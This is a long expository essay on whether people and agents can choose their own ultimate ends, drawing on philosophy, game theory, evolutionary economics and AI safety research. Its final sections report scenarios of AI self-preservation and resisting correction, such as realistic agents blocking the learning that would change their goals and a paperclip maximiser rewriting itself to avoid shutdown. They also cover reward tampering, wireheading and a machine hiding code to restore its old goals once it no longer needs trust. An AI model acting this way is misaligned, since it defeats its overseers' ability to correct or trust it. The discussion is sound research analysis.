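Even if Jane can't create a desire at will, she may have some say over which of her desires guide her. In *Desires, Whims and Values*, Hubin discusses what he calls alien desires, which people feel but don't regard as their own, such as an unwilling addict's craving. A Humean who thinks every desire gives a reason has to accept that the addict has some reason to take the drug, and perhaps a strong one if the craving is very strong.

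One could try to avoid this by saying that only a person's values give her reasons. Her values are roughly the concerns that last, survive reflection and explain many of her other desires. But then nobody would have a reason to act on a harmless whim. Hubin imagines walking home from a formal occasion in the rain and suddenly wanting to take off his shoes and stomp through the puddles. He doesn't value puddle-stomping, yet the whim seems to give him a reason to do it.

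He therefore proposes that values screen desires. Any desire can give a person a reason unless it conflicts with her values. The desire involving the puddles can give a reason, but the addict's craving can't because it conflicts with the addict's values. The craving isn't irrational in itself, since it would give a reason to someone with different values, so the theory is still Humean.

Hubin then cautiously suggests that people can choose some of their values. He doubts that he could will his values to be whatever he wished. But he might choose to treat some of the considerations that already guide him as values, which would then screen out other desires. Suppose that halfway through a symphony Jane feels a faint interest in the music and a strong urge to look at her phone. She can't make the urge go away, but perhaps she can decide that her interest in music is part of who she is and that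 the urge doesn't count.

This would be a real choice about ultimate ends, and a Humean can accept it. Hubin admits that the theory still needs an account of what values are and what happens when they conflict. The regress argument applies here too, because Jane needs other values to choose by. She also needs some initial interest in music, which she can't get by deciding.

### Choosing for a person with different preferences

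Jane has to decide whether to enrol before she knows what it is like to love music. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that this is a serious problem for decision theory when the stakes are higher. Her best-known examples are having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. Nobody can know what either is like without doing it, so nobody can assign it a utility in the usual way, by imagining it. The experience may also change what the person cares about. People who become vampires might be glad they did, but it isn't clear why that should persuade someone who now finds the idea of drinking blood revolting.

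Paul suggests that people can make such choices rationally by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Their present preferences can settle that question. Callard objects to treating people as ignorant of the new life before they choose it, since most future parents have had plenty of chances to learn something about children. Her objection makes the first problem smaller, but the second remains. Even if Jane knew exactly how much she would love music, she would still have to decide how much that future love should count now.

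Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that the student should take a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to each option. Suppose Jane is choosing between the music course and a hiking club. As a child she dreamed of being a pianist, but now she would rather hike. Whichever she chooses, she will come to like it more.

| Option | Utility for Jane as a child | Utility for Jane now | Utility for the Jane who results |
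|---|---|---|---|
| Music course | 8 | 3 | 9 |
| Hiking club | 3 | 6 | 7 |

If the child's preferences get a weight of 0.2 and her present and future preferences get 0.4 each, the course scores 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.4, and the hiking club scores 5.8. If she ignores the child and gives her present preferences a weight of 0.7 and her future ones 0.3, the course scores 4.8 and the hiking club 6.3.

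Jane can also account for uncertainty about how the course will turn out. If she thinks there is an even chance that she will still be bored by music, and would give the course a utility of 1 in that case, the 9 in the table becomes an average of 5. With the first set of weights, the course now scores 4.8 and loses to the hiking club. She can base the odds on what happened to earlier students, so she doesn't need to imagine loving music to decide.

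The method depends on putting the utilities of all three Janes on one scale. This is as difficult as comparing Ann's utilities with Ben's, because each set of preferences has its own unit and zero. Perhaps Jane can find two outcomes, such as a mild headache and a bad one, whose difference matters as much to her now as it did when she was a child, and use that difference as a common unit. But this assumes she can tell how much the headaches mattered to her then without already having a common scale.

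Someone then has to choose the weights. Pettigrew leaves people a lot of freedom in choosing them, though he thinks past selves can have some claim on us, for example because they made sacrifices for our benefit. If Jane sets the weights according to what she cares about now, her present preferences still have a special role, even when she gives them a low weight.

A course in counting grass makes it harder to decide how much weight Jane should give her future self. Suppose the course always works, and its graduates love counting grass more than anyone has ever loved music. If Jane gives enough weight to the person she would become, she should sign up. She could avoid this by giving little weight to a future self who has so little in common with her, but she might then have to discount the music lover for the same reason. A defender of the value-based view would tell her to take the music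 course because music is worth loving and counting grass isn't. A Humean would have to find the difference in something Jane already cares about, such as her admiration for people who love music.

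## The owner who hires a manager with different aims: preferences chosen for strategic gain

Jane hoped that loving music would make her own life better. An ultimate end can also benefit the person who holds it by changing how others act. If customers know that a shopkeeper would happily spend $1,000 on suing someone over $10, they will probably pay him without his ever needing to sue.

Economists have studied preferences chosen for strategic gain most closely in firms. Gori and Sodini's *Managerial delegation theory revisited* traces the idea to papers by John Vickers and others in the 1980s. Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) shows that an owner who cares only about profit can earn more by giving the manager a different aim.

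### Thirty units instead of twenty

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Their managers decide how many units to make, q₁ and q₂, and the price in dollars is then 100 − q₁ − q₂. Each unit costs $40 to make, so firm 1's profit is (60 − q₁ − q₂)q₁.

If manager 1 wants to maximise profit and expects the other firm to make q₂ units, the best response is q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2. Manager 2 reasons in the same way, and the outputs are best responses to each other only when each firm makes 20 units. The price is then $60, and each firm earns a profit of $20 per unit, or $400 in total.

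Now owner 1 pays manager 1 to maximise profit plus $15 for every unit sold, and lowers the manager's fixed salary so that total pay stays the same. To manager 1, each unit now seems $15 cheaper to make, so the best response becomes q₁ = (75 − q₂)/2. Manager 2 still wants only profit, but knows about the bonus and expects firm 1 to produce more. Firm 1 makes 30 units and firm 2 makes 15. The price falls to $55, and firm 1 earns $450 while firm 2 earns $225.

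Owner 2 can do the same. If the bonuses are s₁ and s₂, the managers' best responses give

q₁ = (60 + 2s₁ − s₂)/3,

and firm 1's profit is (60 − s₁ − s₂)(60 + 2s₁ − s₂)/9. Owner 1 maximises this by setting s₁ = 15 − s₂/4. That gives $15 if owner 2 pays no bonus, but both owners are doing the best they can only when both pay $12. Each firm then makes 24 units, the price is $52, and each earns $288.

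| Profits of firm 1 and firm 2 | Owner 2 pays no bonus | Owner 2 pays $12 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Owner 1 pays no bonus | $400, $400 | $256, $448 |
| Owner 1 pays $12 a unit | $448, $256 | $288, $288 |

The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which paying the bonus counts as defecting. Their customers benefit from the lower price.

### Why the rival has to know

The owner gains from the $15 bonus only because manager 2 reacts to it. If manager 2 doesn't know about the bonus, firm 2 goes on making 20 units. Manager 1 then makes 27.5, and firm 1 earns only $343.75. In general, a secret bonus of s dollars costs the owner s²/4 dollars in profit.

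Owner 1 couldn't get the same result by announcing that her profit-seeking manager will make 30 units. If manager 2 believed this and cut output to 15, a manager who wanted only profit would make 22.5 units and earn $506.25. Manager 2 can work this out, so the announcement isn't credible. The bonus makes it credible because manager 1 will then want to make 30 units. For the same reason, owner 1 must not be able to cancel the bonus secretly at the last minute. Fershtman and Judd assume that contracts last long enough for the managers to learn each other's incentives.

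An owner could also order her manager to make a fixed number of units. If owner 2 orders 20 units, a bonus at firm 1 is useless, because manager 2 can't react to it. Fershtman and Judd therefore think their result is more plausible when owners are unsure about demand or costs and want managers who can adjust to what they find.

The best bonus also depends on how many firms there are and how they compete. With n identical firms it is 60(n − 1)/(n² + 1) dollars, which is $12 for two firms, about $5.35 for ten and 59 cents for a hundred. A monopolist pays no bonus because it has no rival to influence. If the firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices, owners discourage sales instead. A manager discouraged from selling charges more, which lets the rival charge more too, and both firms earn more than they would with profit-seeking managers.

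The manager may only ever have wanted money, with selling more now a means to that same ultimate end. But Fershtman and Judd point out that owners could instead hire people who already have the right inclinations. Owner 1 could look for somebody who loves selling for its own sake and values each sale as much as $15 of profit. She could also hire somebody who wants only profit but wrongly believes that a unit costs $25 to make. All three managers would choose the same output. A Humean can criticise the last manager's false belief, but the one who loves selling may have no false beliefs to correct, even though this manager makes more units than would maximise profit.

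### Becoming immune to threats

The economist Thomas Schelling explored similar ideas in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and Parfit uses them in a story about a robbery. A man breaks into a house and hears the householder calling the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber orders the householder to open the safe and threatens to start shooting the householder's children, one by one, unless he gets the gold within five minutes. If the householder complies, the robber may still kill the whole family to get rid of witnesses, but if he refuses, the robber may kill a child to prove that he is serious.

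The householder drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He staggers around, says he loves his children, and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures him, the householder says it is agony and asks him to go on. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber can only run away. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since a man in that state is unlikely to write down the car's licence number.

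Parfit concludes that it was rational to take the drug but that what the householder did afterwards was still irrational. He therefore rejects the principle that acting on a motive can't be irrational if it is rational to acquire that motive and would be irrational to get rid of it.

The drug seems to disconnect the householder's actions from his ends rather than give him new ones. Another of Parfit's stories is closer to a change of ends. Two men live on a desert island and can't hide anything from each other. One turns himself into someone who always carries out his threats, even when this is worse for him. He then enslaves the other man by threatening to set off a bomb that could destroy the island. The slave can't escape by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. So the slave turns himself into someone who always ignores threats, and makes himself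 believe that ignoring them is rational. Threatening him is now pointless, so he is free.

Then the man with the bomb, in a moment of forgetfulness, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The former slave refuses, knowing what will happen, and they both die. Parfit thinks the refusal was irrational, although it had been rational to become someone who would refuse.

In Parfit's story, the slave changes his disposition and his beliefs about what is rational. We could imagine instead that he came to want never to give in to a threat, and wanted this more than he wanted to live. On the Humean view, he makes no mistake in refusing, because refusing serves his new end. On the value-based view, he had an excellent reason to hand over the coconut and failed to respond to it. Both sides can agree that he was wise to acquire the end. Similarly, if someone offers you a million dollars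 to believe that the earth is flat, you have a good reason to acquire the belief, but the offer is no evidence that the belief is true.

### Would a selfish person want a conscience?

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asks whether a purely self-interested person would want a utility function that includes a conscience. He argues that it can be a great advantage if other people know that you blush when you lie. Blushing is embarrassing, but people will trust a blusher in situations where they would otherwise refuse to deal with anyone. In these situations, people do better if they can commit themselves to something they will later be tempted not to do.

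For example, suppose a lender and a borrower have $20 each. If she lends him her $20, he can turn the combined $40 into $100, then either split it equally or disappear with all of it. If she can see that he cares only about money, she will expect him to disappear and refuse the loan, leaving him with $20. If she can see that he would feel too guilty to cheat her, even for an extra $50, she will make the loan and he will end up with $50. Caring about something besides money therefore earns him $30 more.

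Frank developed the idea in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). According to Collins's *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* (2012), Frank treats guilt as a commitment not to cheat and anger as a commitment to punish cheats, even when cool calculation would favour cheating or letting the matter go.

A selfish borrower would do even better by pretending to have a conscience, because he could get the loan and keep all $100. Parfit objects in the same way to the argument that self-interested people should become trustworthy, since it may be best for them to appear trustworthy and break their promises when nobody will find out. This works only if they can deceive people. Friedman, in *The Rational Bully*, argues that most of us are poor liars, so the easiest way to seem honest is to be honest. But if everyone were honest, checking for liars wouldn't be worthwhile, and a competent liar could do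 well.

We can see how this might settle by letting the lender pay $10 to find out for certain what a borrower is like. If a fraction h of borrowers are honest, her expected payoffs are:

- $20 if she refuses to lend;
- 50h if she lends without checking;
- 30h + 10 if she checks and lends only to honest borrowers.

When more than half of borrowers are honest, the lender does best not to check. Cheats then get $100 and honest borrowers $50. When between a third and a half are honest, she checks, so cheats get only $20 while honest borrowers still get $50. If the more successful type becomes more common, the population will settle at about half honest. But if it starts with less than a third honest, nobody lends and honesty has no advantage.

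So a selfish person's answer to Frank's question depends on how well others can detect a conscience and how many people already have one. The conscience also has to be genuine. If the borrower cared about honesty only as a way to get loans, he would stop caring once he had the money, and a lender who could see this wouldn't lend to him. He can have a selfish reason to acquire honesty as an end, but he profits only if he then wants to be honest for its own sake.

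### Preferences that evolve

People can't usually give themselves a conscience at will, though a machine able to rewrite its own ends might give itself one because of how others would react. Preferences can also spread without anyone choosing them. In a 1992 paper, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed models in which people act on their preferences, while their material payoffs (such as money or food) determine how common those preferences become. People with higher payoffs might have more children, or others might imitate them. Güth and Yaari showed in a simple game that a taste for reciprocity can survive, even though it sometimes makes people give up material payoff, because others behave differently towards those who have it.

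Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002), in *What to Maximize If You Must*, prove a much more general result. They call any departure from maximising one's material payoff a disposition, which could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status. In almost every game in the class they study, and for almost every kind of disposition, a player gains from having some of it, as long as the others can see it. Evolution therefore won't lead to a population that cares only about material payoff.

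The two firms show why. If owner 1 secretly introduces a bonus of $1, she loses only 25 cents of profit, because small departures from the best choice reduce profit very little. If manager 2 knows about the bonus and reacts, owner 1 gains $6.44. When a disposition is weak enough, the other player's reaction nearly always affects the player's payoff more than the direct loss does. The reaction can also harm the player, in which case the opposite disposition helps. For instance, a little spite would be useful in a game where a little altruism would be harmful.

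The theorem covers games in which players can adjust their actions by tiny amounts, as the managers can, but not games with a short list of options, such as cooperating or defecting. It shows that some departure from material payoff will persist, but not which one.

Heifetz and colleagues work out one example that is almost the same as the market with two firms. Each player's material payoff is (α − bxⱼ − xᵢ)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the player's own action, xⱼ is the other player's, and b is between −1 and 1. The players behave as if α were higher or lower than it is, which could be overconfidence or underconfidence. Evolution leads to a single bias, b²α/(4 + 2b − b²). If α is 60 and b is very close to 1, the bias is very close to 12, the bonus that both owners chose, although here nobody has chosen it. The players also end up with about 288 each, when they would have had about 400 without the bias.

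A bias that spreads can be good for the population. If b is −0.5, so that each player's effort helps the other, the surviving bias is about 5.5. It makes both players work harder and raises each player's payoff from 1,600 to about 1,666.

### What if nobody can see what you want?

Heifetz and colleagues also let the players see each other's preferences in only some of their encounters. When α is 60 and b is very close to 1, their formula gives these results:

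| How often players see each other's preferences | Bias that survives |
|---|---|
| Always | 12 |
| Half the time | 6.3 |
| One time in ten | 1.3 |
| Never | 0 |

They then allow people to fake their dispositions, with a penalty for doing so. This follows Frank's suggestion that blushing and other signs of emotion come from automatic reactions that also help us escape danger, so a person who could control them might be slower to run from a predator. If the penalty equals the square of the gap between a person's real and apparent bias, everyone evolves to look more overconfident than they are, with a real bias of 9.8 and an apparent one of 12.2. If the penalty is a tenth as large, the real bias shrinks to 3.7 while the apparent one rises to 12.9.

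Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya reached related conclusions in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), which allows any preferences to appear in the population. They proved that when people can see each other's preferences, an outcome can be stable only if no other way of playing would give people a higher average material payoff. When preferences are hidden, people in a stable population behave as if each were maximising their own material payoff, given what the others do.

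This is consistent with the example in which biased players end up with 288 instead of 400, because only one kind of bias can appear in that example. If any preferences could appear, some people might cooperate with anyone who shared their preferences and treat everyone else as before. Two such people running the firms could each make 15 units and earn $450, and their preferences would spread.

Seeing other people's preferences even occasionally can change which behaviour is stable. Suppose pairs of people have to use the same technical standard. They get 1 each if both use the old standard, 2 each if both use the new one, and nothing if they choose differently. If everyone uses the old standard and nobody can see what anyone else prefers, a person who switches gets nothing. But if people occasionally recognise each other's preferences, those who want the new standard can use it when they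 recognise each other and use the old one otherwise. They then do slightly better than everyone else, so the old standard is no longer stable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, adds that a rare signal can have this effect if it fully reveals what someone wants, but if the signal is almost uninformative, the old standard remains stable however often people receive it.

Alger and Weibull (2019) review this research in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*. They conclude that evolution favours people who care only about their own material payoff when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed. If people with a rare new preference often meet each other, for example because families stay in the same area, evolution instead favours those who also give some weight to a Kantian concern, roughly for doing what would work well if everyone did it.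 If everyone can see everyone else's preferences, evolution works against purely self-interested people in virtually all games.

Real people are somewhere in between. We can often tell whether a friend is generous, but we know much less about a stranger we will meet once. These models therefore plausibly explain why people care about honesty and fairness for their own sake, but they don't prove that the explanation is correct.

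### Who does the choosing?

When the owner hires a manager who loves selling, she chooses the manager's utility function to increase her own profit. If she could give herself the same love of selling, she would be choosing her own utility function as a strategy. But, as the regress argument implies, she would still be judging the new function by her desire for profit, which she didn't choose in making that decision.

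Nobody chooses their preferences in the evolutionary models. A borrower whose ancestors prospered because they were honest needn't care about prospering, and may never have thought about why he is honest. He wants to be honest for its own sake, so honesty is an ultimate end for him, whatever caused it to spread.

Economists sometimes call such a preference a bias or a distortion because it departs from material payoff. The words are harmless as technical terms, but they don't imply that the honest borrower is irrational. Material payoff makes preferences spread in the model, and he doesn't have to adopt it as his own end. A preference's success also doesn't count in its favour as an ultimate end. Generosity spreads in some of these games and spite in others, so anyone who thinks generosity is worth wanting for its own sake needs a different argument.

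## The agent that can rewrite its own utility function

An owner who hires a manager with different aims still keeps her own, but it is harder to see why anyone would choose a new utility function for themselves. In a thought experiment described by the LessWrong user erratio, Gandhi is completely committed to not harming anyone, and a pill would make murder seem acceptable to him without changing any of his other values. He refuses it because he doesn't want his future self to do things he objects to now. Telling him that he won't mind after taking the pill wouldn't help, since that is what worries him.

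Gandhi's refusal depends on exactly what he wants. Erratio also imagines that Gandhi is the only person who could kill a researcher about to finish a dangerous AI. If Gandhi wants as few people as possible to die violently, and taking the pill would lead to one killing but prevent a thousand, his present aims count in favour of taking it. If he wants never to kill anyone himself, that aim counts against it, however many lives it would save. Either way, he decides by the ends he already has.

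### Why an agent would keep its ends

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its future self is still pursuing it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) explain this reasoning with a paperclip maximiser that considers switching its goal to making thumbtacks. Since it hasn't changed yet, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and will probably keep the old one.

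If this is right, an agent that could choose a new utility function usually won't. The reasoning resembles the regress argument, in which Ann's and Ben's utility functions each scored their own adoption higher.

But the argument tacitly assumes that the agent judges the future by the preferences it has now. A Gandhi who judged the future by the preferences he would have after taking the pill would see nothing wrong with the murders. The argument also assumes that the agent can predict how changing its ends would change its behavior. If Gandhi couldn't predict this, he might think the pill was harmless.

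### Three ways to score the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows how much depends on these two assumptions. In its model, the agent acts at each time step and then observes something in response. Each action combines something the agent does in the world, such as moving a knight, with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can leave itself unchanged by choosing the function it already has.

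A utility function in this model assigns each history a number from 0 to 1, where a history is a record of everything the agent has done in the world and observed so far. The agent adds up these numbers over all future steps, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. Its policy, or strategy, specifies what it does after each history.

Write uₜ for the agent's utility function at step t, and hₖ for the history up to the end of step k. Everitt and colleagues define three agents, which evaluate an action at step t in different ways:

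| Agent | What it adds up over k = t, t + 1, t + 2 and so on | How it predicts its later actions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | γ^(k − t) × uₖ₊₁(hₖ), using the function it will have by then | By its present policy |
| Ignorant | γ^(k − t) × uₜ(hₖ), using its present function | By its present policy |
| Realistic | γ^(k − t) × uₜ(hₖ), using its present function | By the policies it will actually have |

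Their example is a program that plays chess by typing its moves. After each move it receives a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility function is the reward. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command that replaces this function with one that always returns 1.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program's moves earn an average reward of 0.5. If it uses the bug, it will stop trying to play well, and its later moves will earn only 0.1 on average. The three agents score its options as follows:

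| Agent | Keep the old function | Use the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent expects to give every future step the top score of 1, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The ignorant agent thinks it will go on playing as before. The realistic agent knows that it will play badly, and it still cares about chess when it decides, so it counts 0.5 for the present move and 0.1 for each later one.

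Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to switch to a utility function that gives every history a score of 1, because no policy could score higher. Its behavior after that is hard to predict. It might be indifferent to being shut down, or it might aim only to survive so that it can keep its perfect score.

An ignorant agent is indifferent between two policies that differ only in how they rewrite the agent, so it may choose a disastrous change. A robot that thinks of its mind as separate from its body might damage its own circuits in this way.

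A realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will only adopt policies that are just as good by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches. In the model, every possible observation has some chance of happening. If the agent adopted a policy that would act badly after some observation, its expected score would therefore be lower than if it kept the original policy. An optimal agent wouldn't make that change, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

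This theorem is stronger than an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged. Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, which might just as easily pick a harmful policy. But the new theorem protects only the agent's behaviour, not its utility function. The chess program's utility function could change to value elegant checkmates for their own sake, as long as the program still played as well. The program could also tamper with the chessboard software to receive high rewards without winning, since the theorem covers only changes to the agent itself.

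Everitt and colleagues admit that it is nearly a tautology that realistic agents do well by their original function. It is more useful to know that a designer could easily build one of the other two kinds by accident. But realistic agents resist correction if the designer gave them the wrong function. If the designer meant the function to improve as the agent learned more, a realistic agent would want to stop the learning.

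One could also deny that the hedonistic agent changes its ultimate end. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a machine tampers with the memory unit that records its success. They think we should conclude that we were wrong about its goal, which was a high number in the memory unit all along. Likewise, perhaps the hedonistic chess program never cared about chess for its own sake. It may only ever have wanted a utility function that its situation satisfied, which is an end it didn't choose.

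### A person who chooses her worldview

People seem to give some weight to both what they care about now and what they will care about later. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) models a consumer who does this. Her worldview determines how much she values each experience, and in each period she chooses her worldview for the next. She can pick a pure worldview or a mixture of several, and she can change it without penalty. But she can't bind her later selves, who will act on their own worldviews and may change them again.

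If she does x in a future period, when she has worldview β, her present self, with worldview α, gives that period a score of

(1 − λ) × U(β, x) + λ × U(α, x),

where U(β, x) is the value of x under worldview β. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she gives to her present worldview. Bernheim and colleagues call a person with a low λ mindset-flexible. She also discounts later periods, by a factor δ for each period of delay. The weight λ works much like the one Jane gave to her present preferences when she averaged them with those of the music lover she might become.

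Suppose Gandhi values a murder at −100 now and would value it at 1 after taking the pill, while refusing the pill is worth 0. If his current values get weight λ and his later values get weight 1 − λ, taking the pill is worth (1 − λ) − 100λ, or 1 − 101λ. He would take it only if λ were below about 0.01.

A change of worldview can also go further than the person wanted. Imagine a lawyer who is thinking of moving to the country, with these values:

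| | Stay at the firm | Move to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious worldview | 1 | 0 |
| Contented worldview | 9 | 10 |

She starts out purely ambitious, with λ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5. If she became purely contented, she would move to the country, which scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 per period, the same as staying as she is. If she became half contented, both options would be worth 5 to her and she could stay at the firm, which scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. She would therefore like to become half contented and change no further.

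Once she is half contented, she will evaluate her options differently. Becoming purely contented and moving to the country will then score 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, against 5 for staying half contented at the firm, so she will move. The ambitious lawyer can foresee this and still takes the first step, because one period at 1.4 followed by 1 forever is better than 1 throughout. Proofs in Bernheim and colleagues' online appendix show that people can change in stages like this when every option gives them more utility under one worldview than under the other.

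### A compromise that lasts

Bernheim and colleagues conjectured that people with low mindset flexibility would end up with a pure worldview. Liu (2026) refutes this with a simple example in *Persistent Mixed Worldviews in the Theory of Chosen Preferences*. The example has two pure worldviews and three acts, which we can think of as joining one church (a), joining a rival church (b) and joining neither (c).

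| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worldview | 1 | −3 | 0 |
| Second worldview | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Even mixture | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A person with an even mixture of the two worldviews joins neither church. If she converted fully to the first worldview, she would join the first church and value that at 1. But her present self values it at −1, so each period after converting scores

(1 − λ) × 1 + λ × (−1) = 1 − 2λ.

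Converting to the second worldview scores the same, and staying as she is scores 0. She therefore converts in the next period if λ is below 1/2. If λ is above 1/2, she never joins either church, and the weight on each worldview always stays between 1/4 and 3/4. If λ is exactly 1/2, either can happen.

Liu shows that when λ is above 1/2, she stays out of both churches for ever, because her later selves won't drift towards either one. Let C be the total score of the plan she expects her later selves to carry out. If she puts the plan off by keeping the even mixture for one more period, she gets 0 and then the same plan a period later, which is worth δC. If her plan is the best available, C must be at least δC, so C can't be negative. But when λ is above 1/2, joining either church always has a negative score from her present point of view, and joining neither scores 0. Any plan that included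 joining a church would therefore make C negative, so her plan can't include joining one in any period.

The example is surprising because anyone who adopts either pure worldview keeps it, and nothing prevents the mixed person from adopting one. She stays mixed because she objects to what she would do if she converted. With more churches, even quite flexible people can remain undecided. If there were five, each worth 1 under its own worldview and −3 under each of the other four, an evenly mixed person would value each church at −2.2, and the threshold for λ would fall to about 0.31.

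The compromise can last only because joining neither church has the same value under both worldviews. Liu proves that if each act a person could end up choosing has its highest value under just one pure worldview, the person always approaches a pure worldview in the end, whatever their λ, provided the model has a stable solution. Adding 0.1 to every value under the first worldview would break the tie. This wouldn't change what she does under any given worldview, because it raises the value of all three acts equally. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory such a change would make no difference, since the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary. It matters here because she compares how satisfied she would be under different worldviews.

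The change may take a long time, though. If λ is 0.75, δ is 0.9 and no value differs from its counterpart in the example by more than 0.001, Liu's formula implies that she will stay out of both churches for at least 31 periods, assuming she doesn't choose at random. In practice, she would be hard to distinguish from someone whose compromise was permanent.

### From hedonistic to realistic

Although the two models come from different fields, they can be compared using λ. A consumer with λ near 0 resembles the hedonistic agent, because she scores the future almost entirely by the preferences she will have then. Liu shows that when λ is exactly 0, she enjoys, in every period after the first, the highest value that any available worldview gives to any act. The chess program likewise gets the highest value available to it when it sets its utility function to 1. A consumer with λ near 1 is more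 like the realistic agent, because she scores the future almost entirely by her present preferences while correctly predicting what her later selves will do. When λ is exactly 1, keeping any worldview she starts with, including a mixed one, can be optimal.

The resemblance is only partial. The hedonistic program can give itself any utility function, including one that assigns everything maximum utility, but the consumer has to choose from the worldviews available to her. If living in pain is bad according to all of them, a low λ alone can't make her happy about it. She also knows that changing her worldview will change what she does, even when λ is 0, so she is never ignorant in Everitt and colleagues' sense. The closest thing to an ignorant agent is the naive consumer, also discussed by Bernheim and colleagues, who wrongly expects to keep whatever worldview she chooses next.

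Omohundro's argument therefore applies most strongly when λ is near 1. As λ falls, an agent has more reason to replace an end that is hard to satisfy with an easier one.

### When changing an end serves it

An agent that judges everything by its present ends may still have a reason to change them if others will respond to the change. The theorem about the realistic agent doesn't cover this case, because Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent's observations never depend on how it has rewritten itself. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that makes itself want to honour every contract so that others will be more willing to deal with it.

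Miller and colleagues think an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, would often be able to rewrite its own utility function. They argue that in most cases it would do so only if it expected the change to turn out better by its old function, it cared how others treated it, and others could at least partly see its utility function.

In their main story, a paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to look after them, but it would break the promise as soon as it was safe, and the programmers know that. So it rewrites itself to care equally about paperclips and what its programmers want, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check the change. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off. Later it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips,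 but it no longer wants to.

Other changes would make it a tougher negotiator. Suppose two agents have to split $100 and get nothing if they can't agree. An agent that visibly hates accepting less than $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing. A machine that wants more paperclips and is surrounded by enemies could even make itself hate green ones. Its enemies would then make green paperclips to hurt it, which would serve its original goal.

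Becoming honest wouldn't always benefit the machine. In another example, it has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone, destroy a weak one, and raid just the surrounding fields if it can't tell which kind it faces. If everyone knows that the machine can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true, so its silence will reveal a weak castle. If everyone knows that it can lie, the attacker will ignore its announcements and always raid the fields. Suppose the machine values an untouched castle at 100, a raid at 80 and a destroyed castle at 0. Then it gets 80 if it is known to be able to lie, but an average of only 50 if it is known to be honest.

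How much a machine would change its utility function depends on its surroundings. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to change to impress them. If a machine competes with many equally capable ones and can barely survive, Miller and colleagues expect it to give up almost all its original goals, since any rival that gave up slightly more would have an advantage. A more intelligent machine would also be better at working out which changes would help it, so its ends would depend partly on its intelligence. Miller and colleagues count this as an exception to the strong orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and ends can vary freely in any environment.

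A series of such changes can defeat the end that started it. Suppose a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser become allies by agreeing to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then unexpectedly meet a powerful machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its ends. Fighting would leave them with 40 paperclips and 40 thumbtacks, while giving in would lead to no paperclips and 500 thumbtacks. Because they now care only about the total, they give in, and the former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. The lawyer similarly went further than she had wanted, although she foresaw this.

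Miller and colleagues suggest that the machine could protect itself by making each new utility function strongly penalize any later change that would be worse according to the earlier ones. It might also try to hide a program that would restore its old function once it no longer needed anyone's trust. But after the change, the machine wouldn't want its old function back, so it would have a reason to look for the program and delete it.

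In Häggström's simpler example, a more intelligent machine reads the paperclip maximiser's code and orders it to start caring about preserving ecosystems. The maximiser works out that refusing would lead to fewer paperclips, so it obeys. Häggström expects superintelligent machines to change their ultimate ends rarely or never, except in special situations like these.

These cases are exceptions to the claim that agents keep their ends, but the agent still judges each change by the ends it has at the time. Gandhi uses the same reasoning when he refuses the pill.

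### Is it irrational to drop an end?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to goal preservation even when no other agent is involved. They argue that an agent can abandon an end without failing to take the means to any end it has.

In one example from Southan and colleagues, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she didn't fail on either day. Finlay made a similar point about a smoker who resolves never to smoke again and then lights a cigarette. By the time he lights it, he has stopped intending to quit. Southan and colleagues claim only that a machine that abandoned its goals would not be making a mistake about means and ends. They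 don't predict that intelligent machines will do so.

A critic in an online discussion of the paper replies with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she knows she will lose interest after the first day unless she presses a button that preserves her goal. The critic argues that Marian is irrational if she decides not to press it, because when she decides, she still wants a blue wall and pressing the button is necessary to get one. The paper's answer is that the rule about taking means does not forbid people from setting themselves up to fail at a goal they will no longer have when they fail.

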